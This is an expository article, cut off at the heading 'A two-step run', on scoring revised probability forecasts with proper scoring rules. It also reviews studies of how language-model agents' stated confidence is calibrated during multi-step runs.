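# Scoring a forecaster's probabilities over time, not only the final forecast

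## How a probability forecast is scored, and what changes when it is revised

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event, such as rain tomorrow, a change of government or a program passing its tests. A scoring rule is a formula that takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a score. People use these scores to compare forecasters, to pay them and to train statistical models.

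Most of the theory concerns a single forecast of a single event, but in practice forecasters revise their forecasts. Election modellers update every week or so, the US National Hurricane Center issues new wind probabilities every six hours during a storm, and language-model agents (programs that carry out a task through a series of actions) can report their confidence while they work. Each produces a series of probabilities for one event. Scoring only the last probability ignores the earlier ones, but an evaluator who scores them all has to make sure that the forecaster gains nothing by misreporting any of them.

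A run here means one attempt at a task, or one forecasting question, from start to end. Its outcome Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds or the event happens, and 0 otherwise.

### Scoring a single forecast

The usual starting point is a complaint about gaming. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster who knows the grading scheme may find it easier to work out which forecast will grade well than to work out the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". His remedy was to grade probabilities by their squared error. For a stated probability F, the Brier loss is

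(F − Y)²

A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. It is a loss, so lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives exactly twice this figure and a range from 0 to 2. Anyone who compares numbers across papers should check which version they have.)

Now suppose that the event really has probability q. The average loss from reporting F is

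q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F²
= q − 2qF + F²
= q(1 − q) + (F − q)²

The first term comes from the event's own uncertainty, and the forecaster cannot control it. The second term is the penalty for reporting a probability other than q, and it is zero only when F = q. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score on average, and an error of 0.3 adds 0.09.

Brier's worked example fits the formula. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. On Brier's doubled scale, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and one who gave 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Halving both scores gives a gap of 0.01, which is (0.2 − 0.3)². The real forecaster, who could tell some wet days from dry ones, scored 0.19 on the doubled scale.

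A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The last line of the algebra shows that the Brier loss is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept, in 1956. The word "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

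Many reasonable-looking rules fail the test. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) use the absolute error, |F − Y|, as a counterexample. With q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 honestly gives an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. Under that rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not minimizes their expected loss by reporting 1.

The other standard choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln F after a success and ln(1 − F) after a failure. Its unit is the nat. Here higher is better, though the score never rises above zero. A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it does not. The log score is strictly proper too. The expected score is q ln F + (1 − q) ln(1 − F), its slope in F is q/F − (1 − q)/(1 − F), and this is positive below q and negative above it, so the peak sits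 at F = q. (Many authors flip the sign and treat the log score as a loss. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, the literature contains both conventions.)

The Brier and log scores differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.99 has a Brier loss of 0.998 instead of 0.980, only slightly worse, but a log score of −6.9 instead of −4.6. A forecast of exactly 1 would have a log score of minus infinity, and so would any average that included it.

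The Brier score and the log score can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose that the true probability q is 0.9, one forecaster always reports 0.999 and another always reports 0.7. The first forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.010 higher than it would be from reporting q, and the second's is 0.040 higher, so the first looks better. Under the log score, the expected losses are 0.37 and 0.12 nats higher, respectively, so the second looks better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that the choice of score should therefore depend on how the forecasts will be used.

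A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster who believes 0.6 a reason to report 0.6, but it does not make 0.6 correct. If the real chance is 0.8, her expected score is worse by (0.6 − 0.8)² than if she had reported 0.8. The incentive to report her belief also assumes that she wants the best expected score. A contestant who gets a prize only for finishing first may benefit from exaggerating.

### Calibration and resolution

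A good average score can come from two different qualities. The first is calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. In an example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if 30 percent of the events to which he assigns 30 percent occur. Brier published a series of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated, in which it rained on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had given a probability of 0.8 or more.

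Calibration is easy to achieve, however. Dawid points out that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but that doesn't make him a good forecaster. His forecasts lack resolution, which measures how far forecasts separate cases that end differently.

The average Brier loss equals the uncertainty of the events, minus the forecaster's resolution, plus the calibration error. Suppose three forecasters predict 100 runs, of which 60 succeed. Anna reports 0.6 for every run. She is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her average loss is 0.24, the uncertainty of the events. Ben sorts the runs into two groups of 50. He reports 0.9 for the first group, where 45 succeed, and 0.3 for the second, where 15 succeed. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his resolution of 0.09 lowers his average loss to 0.15. Carl sorts the runs as Ben does but reports 1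 for the first group and 0 for the second. He has the same resolution as Ben, but his calibration error adds 0.05, so his average loss is 0.20.

Anyone with Carl's record could easily recover Ben's forecasts from his by replacing each 1 with 0.9 and each 0 with 0.3. No such replacement works for Anna's reports, because they contain no information about which runs differ.

### Many reports about one outcome

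Now let the forecaster report several times during a run. Write F_1 for the first report, F_2 for the second, and so on up to F_T. Each is an interim report, meaning a probability of the final outcome stated before anyone knows that outcome. All of them together, in order, form the forecast sequence. The history H_t is everything that the forecaster has seen and done up to step t. The honest answer at step t is the true success probability,

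q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t)

which is the chance of success given that history.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, interpret this concretely as the share of continuations that succeed when the run is continued many times from the situation at step t. Engineers can often do this with software by saving the state and restarting from it, but for an election it is only a thought experiment. Dawid had similar doubts about the "true" probability of rain on a given day. It could be defined as the frequency of rain on all days that were alike in every relevant respect, but he doubted that selecting such days was practically meaningful, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. When nobody can replay the run, evaluators have to average over many different runs instead.

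The definition also makes q_t depend on the history a forecaster has observed, so two forecasters with different histories can honestly report different probabilities without either being wrong.

q_t need not climb towards 1 on a run that succeeds. Suppose a programmer has a bug to fix. Half the time the fault is in her own code, and then she fixes it in 90 percent of cases. Otherwise it is in somebody else's library, and she finds a way round it in 20 percent of cases. Before she looks, q_1 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. After she looks, q_2 is either 0.9 or 0.2. If she says 0.55 and then 0.2, she has learned something, not contradicted herself. Averaged over what she might find, q_2 equals q_1 (mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale), but on any actual run the forecast moves up or down. Her own actions can also change the probability. If she deletes the only backup at step 3,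 an honest report should drop at step 3.

Raghu and colleagues stress that a sequence of success forecasts can fall as well as rise, unlike a cumulative mortality curve in medicine. That curve gives the chance that a patient will have died by day 10, by day 20 and so on, and it can never fall because anyone who has died by day 10 has also died by day 20.

*Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) gives a real example. In 2012 the election site FiveThirtyEight published probabilities that the Republicans would win a majority in the US Senate. Six of them, from July 1 to November 6, were 0.425, 0.550, 0.475, 0.198, 0.081 and 0.047. The Republicans did not win a majority. The forecast moved away from the eventual outcome during July, but that alone is not evidence of an error, since the news that month may have favoured the Republicans. The last forecast has a Brier loss of 0.002. The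 average over all six is 0.126, and most of that comes from the summer, when less was known.

### Fixed events and rolling forecasts

Forecasts form a forecast sequence in this sense only if they all refer to the same event. Regnier calls these fixed-event forecasts and distinguishes them from rolling-horizon forecasts, where the event moves along with the calendar. Her data are the National Hurricane Center's probabilities of winds above 34 knots in New York City, from Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. Each "day" runs from 8 am to 8 am.

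| Forecast issued on | Oct 25 | Oct 26 | Oct 27 | Oct 28 | Oct 29 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed event: winds on Oct 28 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | | no |
| Fixed event: winds on Oct 29 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.92 | yes |
| Rolling: winds on the day that starts about two days later | below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.42 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | a new event each time |

In the second row, the Center revises its probability for one event as the storm approaches, so five forecasts share a single outcome. In the third row, the 0.42 is for October 29 and the next figure, below 0.01, is for October 30, so the overnight drop is not a revision. Ordinary daily rain forecasts belong in the third row. Each has its own outcome, so the evaluator can simply score each forecast against its outcome and average the scores.

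As of 2014, Regnier knew of no earlier work on how to evaluate a sequence of revised probability forecasts or on which scores would suit one.

### What the last report hides

The obvious shortcut is to score only the final report. For example, two forecasters might each report three times on a run that succeeds.

| | First report | Second report | Third report | Final Brier loss | Average Brier loss | Average log score |
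|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.117 | −0.385 |
| Forecaster B | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.218 | −0.589 |

A and B tie if only their last reports are scored. But they would have given very different advice to someone deciding at the second step whether to abandon the run. B's 0.2 alone receives a penalty of 0.64, which a final-only score leaves out. Final-only scoring also gives neither forecaster a reason to take the first two reports seriously, since B could have filled them in at random without affecting the score.

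The table does not show that A is the better forecaster, because nobody observes q_t. B's forecasts may have been exactly right. The run may have begun very well (q_1 = 0.95), broken at the second step (q_2 = 0.2), and then recovered through a lucky repair (q_3 = 0.9). A run in a position like the second succeeds one time in five, as this one did.

If B's three probabilities were correct, B would do better than A over many runs restarted from each of the three points, even though A did better on the single run that took place. From the first point, the average loss would be 0.25 for A's forecast of 0.5 and 0.0475 for B's 0.95. From the second, it would be 0.41 for A's 0.7 and 0.16 for B's 0.2. From the third, it would be 0.09 for both. Averaged over the three points, A's loss would be 0.250 and B's 0.099. If A's probabilities had been correct instead, A would have had the lower average loss.

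A score for the whole sequence of forecasts can make honesty the best policy before a run begins, and it can let the better forecaster earn a better total score over many runs. It can't be used to tell whether a forecaster was honest on a single run.

### Judging forecasts as they arrive

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, set out a statistical approach that assesses a forecaster by the forecasts made along the way. He called it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". His later lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe the procedure. After seeing the first i values of a series, the forecaster issues a forecast for value i + 1. When that value arrives, the forecaster takes it into account and forecasts the next one. At the end, the evaluator compares the whole list of forecasts with the whole list of outcomes. Each forecast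 must come before its outcome, a condition Dawid calls "no peeping".

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, add the weak prequential principle, under which the assessment should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that occurred, not on what the forecaster would have said had events gone differently. This suits interim reports well because an evaluator can grade F_1 to F_T against Y without knowing how the forecaster arrived at them.

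The difference lies in the outcomes. In Dawid's setting every forecast concerns the next value in the series, so the forecaster soon learns how it turned out and can adjust before issuing another. Here every report concerns the same Y. New evidence arrives between reports, but the outcome itself comes only at the end, once. (Later work in the prequential line moves somewhat closer to this. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, studies how a forecaster's probabilities evolve over time and includes forecasts several steps ahead.)

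When every report is scored against the same outcome, the honest report is still the only one that minimises the expected Brier loss at each step, however strongly the reports depend on each other. The algebra is the same, with q_t in place of q. But a shared outcome gives much less evidence about calibration. Someone who forecasts rain every day for half a year collects about 180 outcomes, enough for a rough check of calibration, while someone who reports 180 times during a single run collects only one. If that run succeeds, every report below 1 looks too low, and if it fails, every report above 0 looks too high. An evaluator who wants to check the calibration of interim reports therefore needs many runs, and more reports per run will not make up for having too few runs.

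## How agents' stated confidence behaves during a run

An agent in the middle of a run has to decide straight away whether to carry on, change its plan, ask a person or stop, whereas an evaluator can wait for many runs to finish before judging the agent's confidence reports. Each of the agent's decisions weighs a probability of success against the downsides, and a good forecast at the end of the run comes too late to help.

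Suppose asking a person for help carries a penalty of 1 and always rescues the run, while a failure nobody notices carries a penalty of 5. If the true probability of success is q, the average penalty for carrying on is 5(1 − q). This equals the penalty for asking when q = 0.8, so the agent should ask whenever its chance of success is below 0.8. If an agent's stated probability is 0.9 when the true one is 0.6, its estimated penalty for carrying on is 0.5, so it never asks. The actual average penalty is 2, which is 1 more per run than if it asked every time. An agent that stated 0.7 instead of 0.6 would incur no extra penalty, because both values lead it to ask.

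The threshold depends on what asking achieves. If the person can rescue only half of the failing runs, asking is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is below 0.6. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the "intervention advantage", which is the expected utility of stepping in now minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue. An agent that has opened the wrong file and one that has emailed the wrong person may be equally likely to fail, but only the first mistake is easy to fix. Deciding whether to step in takes more than a calibrated probability, but a badly miscalibrated one can easily lead to the wrong decision.

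### Why confidence in single steps does not give confidence in the run

Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each action can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds, even when each confidence is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which a run has two steps, succeeds only if both do, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If heads instead makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

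The size of the error depends on how strongly the steps are linked. Let p_k be the share of runs in which step k succeeds, and s_k the same share among runs with no earlier failure. The chance R that every step succeeds is exactly s_1 × s_2 × … × s_T. Multiplying the p_k instead means replacing each s_k with p_k. Each replacement changes the product by at most |s_k − p_k|, since every other factor lies between 0 and 1. The first step has no earlier failures to exclude, so s_1 = p_1, and

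|R − p_1 p_2 … p_T| ≤ |s_2 − p_2| + … + |s_T − p_T|

With the coin, s_2 is either 1 or 0 and p_2 is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 and the actual error is 0.25. Each term also has a closed form,

s_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1})/R_{k−1})

where R_{k−1} is the chance of reaching step k without a failure and ρ_k is the correlation between doing so and succeeding at step k. The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer. With p_k = 0.95 and ρ_k = 0.1, the gap is 0.007 when 90 percent of runs are still clean and 0.033 when only 30 percent are. The bound soon becomes useless in long runs: in a 20-step case that Lin and colleagues treat as representative, it passes 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

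This algebra uses true success rates at each step, but an agent's stated confidences have errors too. Lin and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, either school mathematics or trivia. Its stated confidence averaged 0.90 to 0.98 per question, but it got only 73 to 79 percent right. The product of its confidences implied that 65 to 91 percent of chains would be entirely correct, but only 29 to 42 percent were. For mathematics questions answered in one shared conversation, the product of stated confidences was 0.840, the product of actual accuracies was 0.372, and the share of fully correct chains was 0.420. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the correlation between answers lowered it by only 0.048.

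Correlation between steps matters more when later steps build on earlier ones. The same researchers ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf. For Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, multiplying the success rates of 20 steps gave 0.490, but the actual share of runs without an error was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274.

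Agents also recover from some errors, which contradicts the assumption that a run fails as soon as one step does. ALFWorld includes a planner that counts the remaining steps to the goal, so Lin and colleagues counted an action as an error if it made the remaining plan longer. After a run's first error, the plan returned to its earlier length in about 60 percent of cases for both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only 10 percent of these runs with Qwen and 8 percent with Llama went on to succeed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the agents having used much of their limited step budget on repairs.

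An apparent mistake need not lower an agent's true probability of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated this probability directly by restarting agents from intermediate points of 107 failed software-repair runs. They also asked four frontier models to judge where each run had gone wrong. For 66 percent of these labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. Two of the newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Grading interim forecasts against such labels may therefore penalise correct forecasts, which is a good reason to grade them against the final outcome.

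### Measuring calibration along the run

Lin and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the final outcomes, the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE). The evaluator pairs every interim report with the outcome of its run and sorts the pairs into bins by reported probability. In each bin, the error is the absolute difference between the average report and the share of successes. TC-ECE is the average of these errors, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

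TC-ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |success share in bin m − average report in bin m|

Because the measure pools all steps, opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent gives a 0.6 chance of success at an early step in some runs, 80 percent of which succeed, and at a late step in an equal number of runs, 40 percent of which succeed. The pooled error is zero, though the agent was off by 0.2 at each step.

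TC-ECE isn't a proper score either, because a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate gets a perfect score of zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report two other measures. The first is the Brier loss averaged over all reports, a simple case of the Trajectory Proper Score (a weighted sum of a proper score over every report in a run). The second is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen report from a successful run is higher than one from a failed run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

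Their main short test used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. Qwen2.5-32B could search or answer, for at most six steps, and at every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. This gave 954 reports with a TC-ECE of 0.125. Broken down by step, the reports looked much worse. (The last row shows the gap after the correction described below.)

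| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached it | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Average report | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Success share | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after correction | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

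The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident later. Most runs that were going well had finished by step 3, so the ones still going were mostly in trouble. The agent lowered its reported confidence after that, but not nearly enough. With the numbers from the help example, an agent acting on the average report of 0.842 at step 3 would carry on, when the success share of 0.680 means it should ask for help.

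The correction was isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates. Fitting it to all steps together cut the pooled TC-ECE to just 0.028, but barely reduced the overconfidence at step 4 and made calibration worse at steps 5 and 6.

Reporting the error of the worst step did not expose the problem either. For the uncorrected reports, that error was 2.3 times the pooled error. But a simulated forecaster with perfect calibration at every step typically produced a ratio of 2.2, because small groups give noisy estimates. The comparison also left out steps 5 and 6, which had fewer than 30 reports each. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap at each step, along with the number of runs.

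Three other models were tested the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions, while Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B worked in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In the next table, "early" and "late" mean steps 1–2 and 4–6 on HotpotQA, and steps 1–10 and 41–50 on ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.657 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
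| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.717 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.514 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.317 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four were more overconfident late than early. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 reports, but its pooled TC-ECE of 0.248 was also worse than Qwen2.5-32B's, although Gemini answered more questions correctly. Llama's late gap of 0.832 means that its average report was at least 0.83 in the last ten steps, while its early gap implies an average of no more than about 0.62 in the first ten, so its confidence rose even though its chance of being right fell.

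In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their individual steps throughout, and slightly more so towards the end, even though they were overconfident about the run as a whole. An evaluator who checked only the step confidences would have concluded that these agents were too cautious.

### Does stated confidence beat a step counter?

An agent's reports should at least beat a forecast based only on how many steps have passed. Lin and colleagues built this baseline by fitting a logistic regression on step number to other runs with known outcomes. In ALFWorld, the baseline did much better than the agents' reports. Qwen3.5-9B's reports had a Brier loss of 0.300 and an AUROC of 0.533, against 0.168 and 0.755 for the baseline. Llama's reports had 0.595 and 0.293, against 0.089 and 0.768. An AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so a supervisor who trusted Llama's higher reports would have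 done worse than one who ignored them.

The step counter does well there because successful runs finish early and failing ones tend to use up the budget. The result was less clear on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-32B's reports had a slightly better AUROC than the baseline (0.591 against 0.562) and a slightly worse Brier loss (0.251 against 0.228), but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini's runs were so short, 2.7 steps on average, that the step number carried no information. Gemini's reports separated successes from failures better than the step counter, but their calibration was much worse.

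The baseline had the advantage of having seen outcomes, so the researchers also applied the isotonic correction to the agents' reports. For Llama, this brought TC-ECE below 0.001, but the corrected forecast had collapsed to a constant of about 0.11, the success share among all reports. Its Brier loss was 0.098, exactly the same as that constant would get. Like Anna's forecast of 0.6 for every run, it was perfectly calibrated but didn't help in deciding which run to stop.

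A step-count baseline is a fair comparison only if it doesn't use the run's final length. On HotpotQA, runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77 percent of the time, and runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13 percent of the time, so the final length reveals much about the outcome. A baseline that used the final length reached an AUROC of 0.645, but nobody could use it during a run.

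The late overconfidence is consistent across these tests, but three of the four models are fairly small and have public weights, and the only frontier model was tested on the short task. It is not yet known how late overconfidence looks in long runs by the strongest current agents.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding run

Stronger models have shown a different pattern on software tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding programming problems, and had three frontier models attempt them. For each attempt they asked the same model for a probability of success before the work began, at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, and after the work was done. These are the average estimates:

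| Model | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Every column covers the same 100 tasks, so well-calibrated estimates would average close to the actual success rate throughout. The model's estimates instead start too high on average, fall during the run and rise again at the end. They rise partly because the final reviewer saw the task and the finished code but not the history of the attempt, so it missed any earlier signs of trouble. The row is therefore not quite a series of forecasts from a single forecaster.

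Kaddour and colleagues call this fall in confidence "cold feet". It improved calibration without making the reports more useful, because confidence fell almost equally on successful and failed runs, and the average confidence of the two groups stayed within 0.05. Between the first and last mid-run checks, GPT's calibration error dropped from 0.32 to 0.19, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and its confidence fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. These figures are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes.

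Overconfidence shrank during these coding runs but grew in the tests by Lin and colleagues. How the runs were grouped may explain part of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues compared runs at the same fraction of their length, so every run counted at each check, whereas with grouping by step number, the late steps include only the runs that are taking too long. But Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence in the last quarter of HotpotQA runs when they grouped by fraction completed, so grouping can't explain all of the difference. The models, tasks and prompts also differed, and the coding prompt included an explicit instruction to look for signs of confusion.

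Asking the final reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on failed tasks (0.12) as on successful ones (0.11), and a standard statistical correction worked far better, with an error of 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that they had found real problems, though neither difference was statistically significant.

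### Methods that judge a finished run

Several recent methods replace or supplement the agent's stated confidence. The best-known ones so far assess a run once, after it ends, which can help someone decide whether to accept the result but not whether to interrupt the work.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The method summarises these probabilities in 48 features, such as how they change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, and their values at the beginning and end. A logistic regression, fitted to finished runs with known outcomes, turns the features into a single probability of success. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are scarce. When fitted to 100 to 400 labelled runs, logistic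 regression had a lower and steadier error than neural networks.

On very hard exam questions from the HLE benchmark, the version with fewer features had a calibration error of 0.031, against 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence. The AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so nearly all of the gain was in calibration. On the easier SimpleQA questions, the method's calibration error was 0.068, close to the 0.071 from rescaling the token probabilities of the last step. The method did better than rescaling on Brier loss (0.140 against 0.178) and AUROC (0.752 against 0.698). Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the features to unfinished runs, which would produce a report at every step, but their main results concern completed runs.

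In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three families of methods on the same runs, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. The methods used token probabilities, the model's assessment of its own transcript, or agreement between the original run and three repeats. Agreement often worked best, and self-assessment was usually the best low-compute option, but no family was reliable everywhere. Results from token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the AUROC was 0.23 using the first step and 0.73 using the average of all steps. Every method gave only one score per finished run. Measuring agreement also requires repeating the task, which is usually impractical when the agent sends emails or deletes files.

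*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to judge a completed run. The method splits the claim that the agent accomplished its task into smaller claims, for instance that the reported bug is gone and that the repair caused no new defects. A language model collects evidence from the run and gives each smaller claim a probability, and the method multiplies these probabilities. It needs no training data and no access to the agent's internals, and the cheaper version costs 4 to 7 cents per run.

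On three benchmarks of software, business and general tasks, that version had calibration errors of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11, compared with 0.18, 0.49 and 0.41 when the same model was asked directly for one probability. Separation hardly improved. The AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on the software tasks, rose from 0.60 to 0.62 on the business tasks, and stayed at 0.65 on the general tasks.

Multiplying the probabilities of the small claims accounts for most of the gain, though it seems a strange choice after the coin example because it treats the claims as independent. King and colleagues acknowledge that they often aren't. In a separate test, building the graph and then asking for one overall probability left the calibration error at 0.35, while scoring the small claims and multiplying brought it to 0.10. Part of the improvement may come from the fact that a product of probabilities can never exceed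 the smallest of them, which pulls overconfident estimates down. But the improvement remained after a general correction for overconfidence, which suggests that checking small claims also helps.

### How early the reports can be informative

The help example depends on having a useful probability while there is still time to act. Evidence on whether agents can provide one is mixed. *Last Step Matters* tracked three kinds of uncertainty signals through long research tasks.

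The signals separated failures from successes mainly near the end of a run, so *Last Step Matters* (2026) recommends letting a run finish and retrying if its final confidence is low, rather than interrupting it midway.

Signs of failure may appear sooner inside the model. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on a model's internal activations and could predict failure from the first round of interaction. They used the predictions to abandon runs early, while limiting how many eventually successful runs they lost. When the system had to keep 90 percent of those successful runs, checking at several early rounds saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much additional computing as the best single check.

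Training can also improve the calibration of agents' stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent attempts each ALFWorld task several times during training, and a proper scoring rule rewards the confidence it states at each step according to how that attempt ends. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. Most of the improvement came from recognising, at the first step, which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was harder, and there was only some early signal of this ability in a second environment, TextWorld.

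Knowing that a task is too hard is enough to justify handing it to a person at the start, but deciding whether to restart requires knowing that this particular attempt is going badly. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tries to identify such attempts by estimating the chance of success at any step. It compares the history so far with a few finished runs of the same task, which holds the task's difficulty fixed.

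## Adding up a proper score over every report

The straightforward way to make every report count is to score each one against the final outcome and add up the results. Raghu and colleagues call the total the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS):

TPS = w_1 S(F_1, Y) + w_2 S(F_2, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

S is any strictly proper score for a single forecast, where higher values are better. The evaluator fixes the positive weights w_1 to w_T before the run. The weights usually sum to 1, which makes TPS a weighted average of the single-forecast scores.

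Forecasting tournaments did much the same years before the name existed. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a four-year geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Competitors updated their probabilities every day. The organisers measured accuracy by averaging the daily Brier scores within each question, then averaging across questions. If they had pooled all the daily scores instead, a question open for six months would have counted about 26 times as much as one open for a week.

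### Why honest reports maximise the total

Take any step t. When the forecaster reports F_t, she knows the history H_t and nothing more. Given that history, F_t is just a number, and Y equals 1 with probability q_t. Her expected score for this step is

q_t S(F_t, 1) + (1 − q_t) S(F_t, 0)

which is the expected score of a single forecast of an event with probability q_t. Because S is strictly proper, this expression has its only maximum at F_t = q_t. Write R_t for the amount by which any other report falls short of that maximum. R_t is never negative, and it is zero only when F_t = q_t.

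Now average R_t over all the histories that the forecaster might meet by step t, multiply by w_t, and add up the steps:

expected TPS of honest reports − expected TPS of other reports = w_1 E[R_1] + … + w_T E[R_T]

No term on the right is negative, so no other way of reporting can beat honest reporting in expectation. Since every weight is positive, the sum is zero only if every E[R_t] is zero, which requires honest reports at every step, except after histories that have probability zero. So TPS is strictly proper for the whole forecast sequence.

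The proof does not require the reports to be independent. They all share one outcome, and each usually resembles the one before it, but the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values however strongly the terms depend on each other. The forecaster can therefore treat each step as a separate problem. Her earlier reports don't change the best report now, as long as reporting a probability does not change the run.

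With the Brier loss, R_t is (F_t − q_t)², and the expected weighted loss splits into two parts:

Σ w_t E[q_t(1 − q_t)] + Σ w_t E[(F_t − q_t)²]

The first sum is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have, and it depends on the runs. If an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails, its runs are easy to forecast, and a forecaster can get a low loss on them without much skill. A comparison of two forecasters is therefore fair only if both report on the same runs with the same information.

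The weights must not depend on the outcome. Suppose an evaluator doubles the weight of every report in runs that succeed. A forecaster with q_t = 0.5 then maximizes her expected score by reporting 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Weights that depend on the run's final length can cause a similar problem, because the length often reveals the outcome. The weight w_t can safely depend on facts known at step t, provided that the forecaster's reports don't influence the weight.

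### A two-step run

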